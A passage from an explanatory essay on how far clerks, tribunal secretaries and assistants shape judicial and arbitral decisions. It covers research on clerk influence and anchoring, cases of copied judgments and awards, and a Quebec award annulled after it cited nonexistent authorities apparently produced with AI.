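The standard error makes these numbers quite uncertain. For the 2000s, the difference between the extremes could plausibly be anything from less than half a vote to a little over three. The estimate also measures votes rather than results, and one changed vote would reverse a 5–4 decision but not a 7–2 one.

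The effect varies widely between types of case. The researchers looked separately at cases that made the front page of the *New York Times*, cases that experts for the publisher Congressional Quarterly classed as legally major, and cases decided 5–4 or 6–3. The table gives the effect of moving from a justice's most liberal clerks to the most conservative, with the votes per 100 cases calculated from the published coefficients.

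| Type of case | Reported rise in conservative votes | Extra conservative votes per 100 such cases | Extra per 100 of all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4% | 2 | n/a |
| Front-page news | 17% | 8 | about 0 |
| Legally major | 22% | 9 | about −1 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 12% | 6 | about −1 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 22% figure for legally major cases is also very uncertain, so it doesn't prove that clerks matter more in those cases than in front-page ones. But the difference between important cases and the rest is fairly well supported, so Rehnquist was nearly right about the typical case but probably wrong about important ones.

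The true effect of clerks' politics is probably larger than these estimates. Data are missing on 28% of clerks, which makes the measure of a chamber's politics less accurate, and random error in that measure pushes the estimates toward zero. One simulation, which assumed that the missing clerks resembled the others, suggested that the real effect was about twice as large. The study's conclusion puts the correction lower, at up to 40%.

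Politics is also only one way in which clerks differ. Two clerks with the same score might give a justice opposite advice on a patent case, and the study would treat them as identical. Rick Swanson and Stephen Wasby surveyed 81 judges on American state high courts, who reported, perhaps misremembering, that a clerk had changed their view of the outcome in an average of 10% of cases. Both this figure and the much smaller 2 votes in 100 could be accurate, even for the same court. If half the changes of mind had favored liberal outcomes and half conservative ones, whatever the clerk's own politics, the method of Bonica and colleagues would have detected no effect.

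### Persuasion or delegation

Bonica and colleagues infer from the pattern in the table that clerks influence justices mainly by persuading them, not by deciding for them. If justices were delegating decisions, they would presumably do so in minor cases that bored them, and clerks would have the most influence there. If clerks were persuading, they would try hardest in the cases they cared about and succeed most often when the justice was unsure. The results fit persuasion better. They held up when the researchers removed unanimous cases, which suggests that the minor cases were not all too easy for anyone to influence.

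This is good evidence that justices don't let clerks decide the big cases, but much weaker evidence about the small ones. Suppose a justice let the clerks decide every dispute about pension plan paperwork. Liberal and conservative clerks would probably decide most of these disputes the same way, so replacing one with the other would not change the votes. The study would then show no influence, even though the clerks had decided the cases alone. The results by subject are consistent with this. One unit of clerk ideology shifted votes by 3.0 percentage points in cases on free speech and other First Amendment rights and by 2.4 points in civil rights cases, but the researchers found no clear effect in other areas, where clerks' politics may matter less.

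Sorting cases by the final vote also makes clerks' influence hard to detect in unanimous cases. If a clerk persuades one justice to dissent from an otherwise unanimous ruling, that case moves out of the unanimous group. The *New York Times* and Congressional Quarterly measures are less open to this objection, although the justices' votes may affect whether a ruling makes the front page.

"Delegation" is also broader in this research than in arbitration law. Bonica and colleagues use it partly for justices who let clerks read and summarize the briefs, since a justice may not notice a slanted summary. Important cases tend to attract more briefs, so justices may depend on summaries most in the cases where the study found the most clerk influence. Slanted summaries could therefore produce the same pattern of votes as clerks openly arguing for an outcome.

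The researchers also tried a more direct test, asking whether clerks had more influence on justices who let them write first drafts. The estimated difference was positive but far too imprecise to settle the question. An earlier version of the study, *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2017), explains that only four justices in the sample did not have their clerks write first drafts. Those four also differed from the rest in many other ways.

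Drafting opinions gives clerks little influence over a justice's vote, because the justices usually vote before anyone writes the opinion. Most of the influence these studies measure must come earlier, through memos and conversations. Bonica and colleagues mention one exception, involving Richard Posner, later a prominent federal judge, who clerked for Justice William Brennan in the early 1960s. In *Sanders v. United States*, Posner apparently misunderstood Brennan's instructions and drafted an opinion for the side the justices had voted against. Brennan and the others found the draft convincing enough to change their votes.

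Posner's draft reversed the outcome, since a clerk who had understood the instructions would have produced the opposite result. Even so, the justices did not delegate the decision if they went back over the case and were convinced. The episode supports Partasides's warning about writing, because the attempt to explain one decision revealed a better case for a different one. But it also shows that a well-written draft can overturn a conclusion its readers had already reached, and we can't tell from the story whether they would have found an equally good draft for the original side just as convincing.

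Newer evidence on persuasion comes from advocates. Shieh, Szmer and Bird (2025) found that lawyers who had once clerked at the Supreme Court were more likely than others to win the votes of both the justice they had worked for and the other justices. Lawyers who had clerked only for federal appeals courts did about as well. So knowing how judges work may help a lawyer persuade them, beyond any personal connection. But law clerks are unusually strong lawyers to begin with. And unlike an advocate in court, a clerk can talk to a justice in private, with no opponent there to reply.

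### Choosing which cases to hear

Clerks may have more influence over which cases the Supreme Court hears. The Court accepts only 1–2% of the requests it receives, and the justices can't study them all closely. Most justices share their clerks for this work through the cert pool, in which one clerk reads each request and writes a memo to all the participating justices recommending whether to accept it. Palmer's *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* reports that Kenneth Starr, a former clerk who later argued cases for the US government, complained that the justices had ceded too much power to their clerks.

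Holvast and Mascini (2020), in *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?*, describe a study in which David Stras compared clerks' recommendations with the Court's decisions in four different years. They agreed 98–99% of the time. That rate seems to support Starr, but it is almost meaningless as a measure of influence, because a clerk who recommended refusing every request would have agreed with the Court just as often. Among the requests that the Court accepted, agreement was only 66–74%, so the justices regularly accepted cases against the clerk's advice and could not have been approving every memo automatically.

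Agreement between clerks and justices has a second weakness as evidence that clerks sway justices. A clerk who wants to be right may recommend what the justices seem likely to do anyway, in which case the justices are influencing the clerk.

Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, addressed part of this problem using Justice Harry Blackmun's private papers. They estimated how each justice would probably have voted without the clerk's advice, then tested whether the recommendation made a further difference. They found that it did, but less so when the justice and the clerk were further apart politically. *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, a later study of how clerks' training affects these requests, describes the influence as limited to certain strategic and ideological conditions.

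This suggests that justices discount advice from clerks whose politics they distrust. That protects them against the slanting Rehnquist worried about, but only if they know the clerk's politics, and it does little against a careless clerk who shares their views. The estimate depends on how well the researchers could predict a justice's vote without the memo. If a justice had private reasons to favor a case and the clerk knew them, the recommendation could seem to have caused a vote the justice would have cast anyway.

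Rehnquist still worried about slanted recommendations as chief justice. In 1996, according to a memo that Peppers and Zorn quote from another account, he was displeased that clerks were not respecting the random assignment of requests. Random assignment was meant to stop politically charged requests from regularly going to clerks with a stake in them.

In a survey by Artemus Ward and David Weiden that Holvast and Mascini cite, former clerks said they had the most influence at the stage of choosing cases. This is plausible, since a justice who has a minute for a request must rely on someone. A bad refusal is also hard to notice, because few people study a case that the Court never heard, whereas lawyers and other judges can criticize an opinion.

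### What writing style adds

The yearly change of clerks also helps researchers study who writes the Court's opinions. Russia's linguists needed samples of each candidate's writing, but clerks rarely leave any. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, avoided the problem by measuring the variation in each justice's use of function words (small grammatical words such as "upon"). The style of a justice who relies on clerks should vary more than that of one who writes alone, both within a term, when several clerks are writing, and from one term to the next, when new clerks arrive.

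Holvast and Mascini report that Rosenthal and Yoon found style varied more as justices gained more clerks. Keith Carlson, Michael Livermore and Daniel Rockmore reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from a large collection of opinions covering the Court's whole history. Judges' own accounts are consistent with this finding. In two large surveys that Holvast and Mascini cite, about 95% of federal appeals judges and 97% of federal trial judges said they delegated the drafting of opinions.

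The trend alone would not prove that clerks caused the variety, because much else about the Court changed as the number of clerks grew. It is stronger evidence when combined with the surveys. But, as in the Yukos case, evidence of who wrote a text doesn't show who decided. Rosenthal and Yoon quote Posner as writing that he didn't care who wrote opinions "provided the judges decide the outcome".

Bonica and colleagues also checked whether clerks' politics had more effect on the votes of justices whose writing style varied more. The estimate was again slightly positive but too imprecise to mean much. The evidence that clerks write opinions is strong, and the evidence that they affect some votes is reasonably good, but nobody has shown that clerks have the most sway over the justices who leave more of the writing to them.

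### An experiment with Dutch judges

These studies all rely on the natural turnover of clerks or on records of what they advised. Holvast and Mascini instead varied the assistant's advice in a survey of Dutch judges who hear disputes between citizens and public authorities. Assistants in these courts don't work for just one judge, and some stay for their whole career. They prepare a memo before the hearing, take part in the judges' deliberations and usually write the first draft of the judgment.

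The judges all read the same short invented case. A mayor had ordered a mother and her three children to leave their home after drugs were found there, and the mother wanted the court to suspend the order. About a third of the judges, chosen at random, also received a memo stressing points in the mother's favor. Another group received a memo stressing points in the mayor's favor, and the rest received no memo. Neither memo openly recommended a result. The judges then rated how likely they were to suspend the order, from 1 to 10.

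Judges who read the memo favoring the mother gave an average answer of 7.0, compared with 5.0 for those who read the memo favoring the mayor and 5.3 for those who had no memo. The two-point gap between the memos is strong evidence that the assistant's choice of emphasis mattered. Supreme Court justices can hire clerks who share their views, but chance determined which memo these judges read, so selective hiring can't explain the gap.

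Only the memo favoring the mother led to answers clearly different from those given without a memo. The small gap for the memo favoring the mayor could mean that the facts already favored the mayor, or that the 63 judges analyzed, about 21 per version, were too few to detect an effect. Holvast and Mascini also adjusted the averages for differences between the judges, using only characteristics that turned out to be related to the answers. Choosing adjustments after seeing the data makes a result somewhat less certain.

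The researchers report that the memos explained 16.7% of the variation in the judges' answers. That figure depends on how strongly they worded the memos and how finely balanced they made the case, and they chose a case that left the judges some discretion. A judge who moves from 5 to 7 on the scale may or may not decide a real case differently, so the figure does not mean that assistants determine one judgment in six.

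Real memos might have less effect than those in the experiment, because a judge also has the full file, the hearing and sometimes colleagues to talk to. But the effect might also be larger, because the judges reported that real assistants usually advise them on the outcome, while the memos in the experiment only changed the emphasis. The participants knew the study was about assistants, which could have made them more guarded. About 27% of the eligible judges took part in the survey, and those who did may not be typical.

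In the same survey, 80 judges answered questions about a recent real case. Of these, 61% said the assistant had contributed considerably or very considerably to the outcome, and only one said the assistant had contributed nothing. Yet most judges said they rarely adopted a draft unchanged or let an assistant write one without instructions. These answers describe a joint effort in which the judge stays in charge, though judges have an obvious reason to describe it that way. *Informal collegiate deliberations* (Stoepker, 2025) likewise describes Dutch law clerks who write memos, guide discussions and influence results, but such a description doesn't show how often a different clerk would have changed a judgment.

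In a companion article, *Explaining Judicial Assistants' Influence on Adjudication*, Mascini and Holvast (2020) found no relationship between assistants' influence and either judges' time pressure or the complexity of a case. The risks that judges saw in relying on assistants did help explain how much influence they allowed. A small survey can easily miss a real relationship, so time pressure may still matter. But the results suggest that judges differ in how much they trust their assistants, and not just in how busy they are.

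Judges also differ in what they read first. In earlier research by Holvast, some Dutch judges said they sometimes read the court file before the assistant's memo to avoid becoming biased. Most started with the memo and used it as a guide to the file. The experiment varied what the memo stressed but not when the judges read it, so it can't show whether reading the file first protects judges from bias.

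## How approving a draft differs from deciding

A judge who reads an assistant's memo before the file may still think the case through. But lawyers have argued for decades that judges and arbitrators tend to think less, and less well, when they approve a draft by a clerk or secretary than when they have to write the text themselves. This argument combines several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

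### The argument, premise by premise

1. People who write out their reasons discover gaps in them. People who only approve a draft miss this test.
2. Reviewers start from the draft's conclusion and don't move far enough away from it.
3. Reviewers can see what is wrong with the draft, but not what the drafter left out.
4. Reviewers mistake good prose for good analysis.
5. Reviewers check less and less as they get used to acceptable drafts and have more of them to read.
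6. People who approve a draft are therefore less likely to notice that the result is wrong than people who had to work it out and write it up themselves.

Any one of the first five would give the conclusion some support. The conclusion could still be false if drafts also improve judgment enough to outweigh the harm.

### Writing as a test

An argument with a missing step can seem complete in someone's head. Suppose the arbitrators in the warehouse case agree in conversation that the builder is responsible for all seven months of delay. Whoever writes the award then has to explain why it doesn't matter that the buyer approved some drawings late. If there is no good explanation, the writer will probably find this out while trying to write one. Some American judges say an opinion "won't write" when this happens.

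When a secretary writes the award, the test still happens, but the secretary discovers the problem instead of the arbitrators. If the secretary reports it, the arbitrators get the same warning they would have had from writing the award themselves, but they get no warning if the secretary fills the gap with a plausible answer, as Brandt did. Junior lawyers whose boss has already announced the result may well be tempted to do this.

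The story of the law clerk Richard Posner, whose mistaken draft persuaded the justices to change sides, shows that writing can change a decision. Experiments with judges are less encouraging. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) cites research in which irrelevant figures influenced people less when they had to explain their choices. But it also cites the same team's 2009 study, in which asking judges to explain their damage awards did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant figure.

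One possible reason is that nobody can derive the value of a person's suffering step by step. A judge could write the same thoughtful paragraph about an injury and end it with $500,000 or $1 million. Writing should be a better test of an argument with distinct steps, such as whether a contract allows a claim and whether the claim was brought in time. It should also be a better test when the writer hasn't yet settled on an answer, since Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who have already taken a position mostly try to justify it. An arbitrator who writes up a fixed conclusion may be no more self-critical than a secretary who does so.

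### The pull of the first figure

The best evidence in this argument concerns anchoring, the pull of a first figure or conclusion on later judgments. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common mental illusions, including anchoring. Above the Law quotes the sample size from the article.

The judges read about an invented case in which a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them did so immediately and awarded an average of $1,249,000. The other half first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all of them denied the motion, which was frivolous, but they then awarded an average of $882,000. The $75,000 figure they had just rejected moved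 the average award 31% of the way toward it (a drop of $367,000, out of a distance of $1,174,000).

Judges also find it hard to ignore a figure they are legally barred from using. In a later experiment with similar materials, the researchers told some judges what the plaintiff had asked for in settlement talks and reminded them that they could not use this information. Compared with judges who heard no figure, those told that the plaintiff would have accepted $175,000 gave lower awards, and those told that the plaintiff would not take less than $10 million gave higher ones. An arbitrator who decides to treat a secretary's figure as only a suggestion may have the same difficulty.

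This effect has turned up in many experiments. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. It measured the effect in standard deviations (d), a unit based on how spread out the participants' answers were. It also estimated how much smaller the effect would be if researchers had published every study, including those that found little. The last column of the table converts the corrected figures into the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other, assuming the anchor pulls upward and the answers follow a bell curve. With no anchoring, that chance would be 50%.

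| Comparison | Published effect (d) | Corrected effect (d) | Chance of the higher answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw an anchor and people who saw none | 0.58 | 0.40 | 61% |
| People who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one | 0.91 | 0.62 | 67% |

Legal training reduced anchoring only slightly, if at all. In the studies with a no-anchor group, the effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Figures that had nothing to do with the case influenced participants almost as much as relevant ones, such as a reliable expert's estimate. In these studies, the effect was 0.52 for irrelevant anchors and 0.59 for relevant ones.

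*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger analysis covering 2,601 results across all fields, also reports a large effect that remains large after correction. It reports little or no effect for incidental numbers, which people see but don't compare with anything. But a reviewer has to ask whether a figure in a draft award is too high or too low, and that kind of comparison reliably produces anchoring.

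Nearly all of this evidence comes from short invented cases. A real arbitrator spends months on a dispute and has seen many other figures by the time a draft arrives. It's hard to say how much this reduces anchoring. In the studies with a no-anchor group, the effect was somewhat weaker when participants read a longer description of the case (0.43, against 0.55 for a short one), but strongest when they watched or listened to a simulated trial (1.10, from only ten results).

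### From figures to reasons

These experiments are about numbers, but the most important decision in an award is often which side wins. Whether the findings apply to that decision depends on why anchoring happens, and psychologists disagree about that.

On one account, people who consider a figure begin by looking for reasons it might be right, and they still have those reasons in mind when they choose their own answer. If so, an arbitrator who reads a draft in the builder's favor will more readily think of evidence for the builder, and the draft will influence the arbitrator's view of the whole case.

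On the other account, the first figure only distorts how people turn an impression into a number. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon in which people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had first estimated the weight of a raccoon. The raccoon estimate did not change how many grand pianos they thought would balance the giraffe, so their impression of its weight was the same and they only chose a smaller number of pounds to express it. If drafts work like this, an arbitrator who reads that the deduction for delay should be €3 million may choose too high a figure, but won't think any worse of the builder.

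Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't favor either account. The anchoring research therefore gives good grounds for worrying about the amounts in a draft, but only indirect grounds for worrying about its reasoning. The Dutch experiment with slanted memos is more relevant because the assistant's choice of emphasis changed how judges leaned on a yes-or-no question.

The claim about omissions follows partly from logic, since a reviewer who reads only the draft can't see what it leaves out. It is harder to say how often reviewers who also have the file miss an omission, because an omission that nobody notices leaves no record.

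The claim about fluent prose has the least direct support. It is plausible, and advocates believe that good writing persuades. But a well-written draft is also more likely to come from someone who understood the case, so a reviewer who trusts it more isn't necessarily making a mistake. To test the claim, researchers would have to give reviewers the same flawed reasoning in good and bad prose and compare how many noticed the flaw. In the court cases, the effect of the prose can't be separated from the reviewer's trust in the writer.

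### How a draft can improve a judgment

Real judges have biases before any assistant writes a word, but the argument so far has compared the person who approves a draft with a judge who starts with none. In the 2001 experiment, a frivolous motion lowered the awards even though no clerk was involved. A good memo on what courts had awarded for similar injuries might have raised them again.

Some evidence suggests that a second opinion weakens the pull of the first, but not enough to rely on. In studies that had a no-anchor group, Bystranowski and colleagues found an anchoring effect of 0.63 when the case contained one prominent figure and 0.40 when it also contained a competing one. But studies that compared high anchors with low ones showed no such reduction, and few studies of either kind included a second figure.

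Being influenced by someone else's figure can reduce an error or create one, depending on the right answer. Adler, the president in the warehouse case, first had a deduction of about €1 million in mind, and Chen, the other lawyer at the firm, put it at €3 million in a note. If Adler had moved 31% of the way toward Chen's figure, as far as the judges moved toward the frivolous motion, he would have settled on about €1.6 million. If the right answer was €2 million, this would have cut his error from €1 million to about €0.4 million, even though Chen's figure was as wrong as his first one. If the right answer was €1 million, it would have made a correct estimate about €0.6 million too high.

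The note helped in the first case because Adler and Chen were wrong in opposite directions. An assistant who tends to make the same mistakes as the boss can't provide this benefit. Justices who hire like-minded clerks lose some of it, and so do arbitrators who tell a secretary what they think before asking for an analysis.

Editing can also be a way of deciding. An editor who checks each paragraph against the evidence and cuts conclusions that don't follow is doing much the same work as an author, and may be more willing to cut someone else's sentences than their own. Reynolds, the arbitrator in Total Support, said he restructured his assistant's draft and rejected parts of it. If he did, it is hard to see what he would have gained by writing the first version himself.

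This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks arbitrators must write their own awards. It is a weaker defense of what signatories actually do, because it assumes that they know the file, have formed some view of their own, and are willing to start again if the draft is bad. A draft is useful advice to signatories who meet these conditions, but the signature of someone who meets none of them adds nothing to it.

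### Thousands of petitions that no judge read

The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal in Gretna, Louisiana, shows how little a review can involve. It is a state court, unrelated to the federal appeals court of the same name. The court reviewed petitions from prisoners who said they had been wrongly convicted or sentenced. Many of them had no lawyer and wrote the petitions themselves. Louisiana law required three judges to consider each petition.

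According to a ProPublica investigation, the minutes of the court's monthly judges' meeting on February 8, 1994, contain two sentences on a proposal by Edward Dufresne, who later became chief judge. Panels of three would rule on these petitions only if they were "special or unusual," and Dufresne would oversee the rest. In practice the work went to Jerrold Peterson, the court's staff director. He wrote 15 standard rulings for his assistant to cut and paste, and they went out under the names of three judges. Most were a sentence or two long and vague enough to fit almost any claim. A couple were labeled "grants" but did little more than give a prisoner access to a trial transcript.

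By the time this ended in May 2007, the court had disposed of at least 5,000 petitions in this way, according to ProPublica's count from the court's records. It had also collected at least $1.7 million in fees for them, mostly from local governments. Louisiana courts generally charged $50 for a petition, but by 1999 this one was charging $300.

The practice became known because Peterson described it in letters he wrote shortly before he killed himself, after the judges had fired him over another matter. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schexnayder, 2019), a prisoner's request to the US Supreme Court, quotes one of the letters at length. Peterson wrote that he had prepared every ruling and that a judge had signed each one "without so much as a glance at the application." He added that the other two judges on the panel never knew the prisoner had filed anything.

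Peterson had been dismissed and so had reason to exaggerate, but the minutes and the list of 15 rulings support Peterson's account. Former staff members also confirmed to ProPublica that the panel was a pretense, and one former clerk said, "Everyone knew about it."

Even Peterson's letters did not expose the practice at once. He had sent one to the state's commission on judicial misconduct, which never made its investigation public, and another to the *Times-Picayune* newspaper, which didn't mention the letter in its first article on his death. The story came out in 2008, only after Karla Baker, a lawyer who had been close to Peterson, took the minutes and the list to a former client in Angola, the state's largest prison. Within three months, 299 prisoners had petitioned the state's highest court.

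Prisoners who helped others with their legal papers had been suspicious for years because this court answered petitions within days, in wording that never varied, while other appeal courts took months. Each denial looked normal by itself, so only people who saw many of them could notice the pattern.

Ordinary review did not uncover any of this in 13 years. In *State v. Cordero* (2008), Justice Kimball of the Supreme Court of Louisiana wrote an opinion defending the court's response to the scandal. She pointed out that its seven justices had already reviewed many of these cases in earlier proceedings, which means they had the stock denials in front of them and had not noticed the problem. A higher court normally asks whether a prisoner deserves relief. It assumes that the judges named on the lower court's order have read the petition, and a one-sentence denial contains nothing that could prove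 otherwise.

In *State v. Cordero*, the Supreme Court of Louisiana sent the petitions back to the Fifth Circuit for reconsideration by panels of three, drawn at random from five judges who had played no part in the old system. The Fifth Circuit had proposed this plan. Justice Weimer dissented in part and wanted judges from outside the Fifth Circuit, to avoid any appearance of impropriety. Kimball replied that using judges from other courts would overload those courts, and that hiring retired judges would cost about $200,000, roughly an eighth of what the Fifth Circuit had taken in fees.

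The new panels took three years to review the petitions of 454 prisoners. Apart from a dozen procedural mistakes, they upheld every denial.

This is poor evidence that the missing review made no difference, because very few such petitions succeed in any court. If 2 in 100 deserve relief, denying every petition unread gives the right result 98 times. Likewise, a clerk who recommended rejecting every case would nearly always agree with the US Supreme Court. The test of review is whether it catches the other two. The panels were also judging the work of close colleagues. When the US Supreme Court turned down that prisoner's case in 2019 (*Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden*), Justice Sotomayor wrote that the procedure "raises serious due process concerns."

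At least five people whose claims the Fifth Circuit rejected in those years were later exonerated. One was Nathan Brown, who was serving 25 years for attempted rape. His petition argued that his lawyer should have insisted on a DNA test, and the court rejected it in one sentence about a week after he filed it. The later panel read his claim but decided that leaving out DNA evidence was trial strategy. Innocence Project lawyers eventually obtained a test, which identified another man as the attacker. Brown's case supports both sides of the argument about review, because three judges who considered his claim reached the same wrong answer as a judge who had not looked at it.

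The Louisiana case also complicates the claim that heavy workloads cause cursory review. The Fifth Circuit had the lightest caseload of the state's five appeal courts. In the year before the 1994 meeting, it received 235 of these petitions, while the court that covers New Orleans received 1,031. A better explanation is that the judges didn't expect to find anything. A former clerk told ProPublica that they "never planned to give any of these people any relief anyway." Similarly, Mascini and Holvast's Dutch survey found no link between judges' time pressure and their assistants' influence. Lightening a reviewer's workload may therefore do little to improve review if the reviewer is already sure that checking is pointless.

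### Judges who copy from one side

In many American trial courts, lawyers submit proposed findings of fact, and the judge may adopt the winning side's version. This might seem worse than relying on a clerk's draft, because a clerk isn't paid to favor one party.

The leading American case is Anderson v. Bessemer City, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. A woman had sued a North Carolina city for refusing to hire her because of her sex. The trial judge announced that she had won, outlined the reasons, and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings. The city had a chance to object, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Court criticized judges who adopt a party's findings word for word. But it held that even those findings count as the judge's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong.

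The Supreme Court of Canada faced a more extreme example in 2013, in Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital. The trial judge had awarded damages for a brain injury at birth and copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court refused to set the judgment aside for copying alone. It presumed that judges do their duty, and required the defendants to show that a reasonable person would conclude that this judge had not thought about the issues. The judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments, which was evidence of independent thought. The Supreme Court then examined the merits and overturned part of the liability ruling.

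Singapore's courts have been more willing to draw conclusions from copying. In Lim Chee Huat, a criminal case, a district judge copied so much of one party's submissions that the judgment repeated a typing error from them. The appeal court held that a reasonable observer could conclude that the judge had not exercised independent judgment at all. It therefore gave the judge's view no weight, reviewed the evidence itself, and reached the same result.

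A copied typing error is better evidence that a judge did not read the text closely than a high percentage of copied text is. A judge who has thought hard and agrees with one side might reasonably borrow its wording. According to Fadel's *Arbitral Awards* (2025), arbitral tribunals commonly paste the parties' arguments into the part of the award that describes them, and often ask for Word versions of the submissions to save time. But someone who reads a sentence closely enough to decide that it is true will probably notice a typing error in it.

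Ordinary review worked fairly well in these cases, at least for detecting the problem. The losing side had received the winner's submissions during the case, so its lawyers only needed to compare them with the judgment. Because court judgments can be appealed, higher courts could also redo the analysis, as they did in Canada and Singapore. Appeal courts don't always use this power, though. ProPublica reports that federal judges in the United States have declined to intervene even where a state judge adopted the prosecution's brief as the ruling, "typos and all," because federal law requires them to defer to state courts.

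### An award built from other awards

In arbitration, no appeal court can redo the analysis, and the source of copied text may be confidential. Both points mattered in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025). The case is unusual because the copied text came from the presiding arbitrator's earlier cases, not from an assistant.

DJO manages a network of freight railways in India. In 2017 the Indian government raised the minimum wage, and three groups of contractors claimed extra payment from DJO under similar contracts, each in a separate arbitration. A former Chief Justice of India presided over all three tribunals, but the other two members of the third tribunal had not sat on the first two. The first two tribunals found largely for the contractors in July and August 2023. The third did the same that November, and at least 212 of its award's 451 paragraphs (47%) came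 from the two earlier awards.

DJO applied to set the third award aside, and pointed to several mistakes that the reused text had brought with it:

- The award discussed calculations that DJO had supposedly submitted. DJO had submitted them only in the other arbitrations.
- It quoted the price adjustment clause from a different contract, with a different formula.
- It applied India's arbitration statute to interest and costs, although the arbitration was legally based in Singapore.
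- It cited about 60 legal authorities that neither side had mentioned.

In all three cases, DJO argued that the contractors had given notice of their claims too late. In the third, it also argued that they had failed to keep the records the contract required. The third award summarized DJO's argument in essentially the same terms as the earlier awards and left out the point about records. Such an omission is hard to spot, because someone who read only the award would not have known that DJO had made the point.

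The contractors replied that the tribunal had written new paragraphs for DJO's new arguments, that the errors had not affected the result, and that copying was just a "short cut" for expressing decisions it had properly reached. This is close to the general defense of editing, and it has some merit, because a judge who has just decided two nearly identical disputes would waste time rewording the same reasoning.

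The Court of Appeal rejected the contractors' defense and upheld a lower-court judge's decision to annul the whole award. It asked whether a fair-minded observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had not kept an open mind, and found that the observer would. An arbitrator who used earlier awards as a starting point would appear anchored to their conclusions, and the leftover errors strengthened that impression. The court also objected that the parties had no chance to comment on material from the other cases. It did not suggest bad faith, and it did not have to find that the president had actually failed to think.

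The court used "anchoring" more broadly than most of the experiments, which measure the influence of a number rather than a whole line of reasoning. But the facts give the broader use some support, because the presiding arbitrator knew the subject very well and still missed differences between the contracts.

Writing one's own decisions does not necessarily solve the problem. The president of the railway tribunal was reusing awards he had been responsible for. In an earlier Singapore case, Yap Ah Lai, a district judge copied the key reasoning from one of his own judgments into another and gave both offenders the same sentence, despite important differences between their cases. The appeal court reduced the sentence under appeal. The danger seems to come from starting with a finished text, whoever wrote it. A secretary who knew nothing of the railway tribunal's earlier awards might have written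 a fresher draft than its president did.

Reuse can be done properly. The Court of Appeal contrasted this case with CNQ v CNR, in which one arbitrator decided two related disputes between the same parties in the same way. There the parties had been able to address the first award during the second case, and the arbitrator had to compare the two disputes to explain how they were alike and different.

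There was no evidence about whether the two co-arbitrators knew of the copying. The Singapore court said that if they didn't, this "raises significant questions as to how they too could have missed" the errors. They could have caught the wrong clause by opening the contract. In P v Q, the co-arbitrators' trust in their chairman's drafts did no known harm, and the judge saw no reason to remove them for it. But that case was about whether to blame the co-arbitrators, while the Singapore case was about whether the parties could rely on the award. The Singapore court held that the co-arbitrators' ignorance, if they were ignorant, could not save the award. It also treated the arbitrators' unequal access to the earlier material as a separate problem.

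Lim, D'Costa and Campbell note in *Arbitration* that the copying came to light because the awards had a common respondent. That respondent, DJO, had all three awards and could compare them. This was an ICC arbitration, so the ICC's court should have examined the draft before the arbitrators signed it, but the errors remained. The ICC had no obvious way to recognize the copied text, because another institution's rules governed the two earlier cases, but it could have noticed that the award applied the wrong country's arbitration law.

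If a different company had lost, it would have seen an award with a misquoted clause, the wrong statute and references to calculations it had never made. It might have suspected that something was wrong with how the tribunal had worked. But without the other two awards, a court could easily have treated the errors as ordinary mistakes, which are not a ground for annulment.

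## Awards and judgments drafted with AI

The telltale errors in the railway award came from the presiding arbitrator's earlier cases. Some awards and judgments now contain a different error, citations of cases or articles that do not exist. AI models can invent such citations, known as hallucinations, which look just like real ones. A Canadian court has treated invented citations as proof that an arbitrator delegated his decision, applying the rule that already covered law clerks and other human assistants. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious about what these citations prove, or have held that it doesn't matter who made the decision.

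### Five authorities that did not exist

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) is the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019. Its first resident did not arrive until July 2022, and Osman claimed about C$1.2 million for the time in between. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. ARIHQ gave notice in August 2024.

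The arbitrator was Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten names. The health authority asked him to dismiss the claim because the notice was late. ARIHQ and Osman replied that Quebec law allows three years to sue for breach of contract and does not let contracts change that period. Jeanniot held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on August 8. He reasoned that the 90-day deadline was a negotiated condition for bringing a claim, which the law treats differently from a limit on the time to sue.

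Jeanniot supported this with five authorities: an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers for the three decisions led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award, which Jeanniot had cited as an example of a 30-day deadline in a contract, did not exist. The closest real match was a case about a 30-day deadline in Quebec's labor code. Jeanniot's own reasoning cited no other authorities, and the remaining references in his award were in summaries of the parties' arguments.

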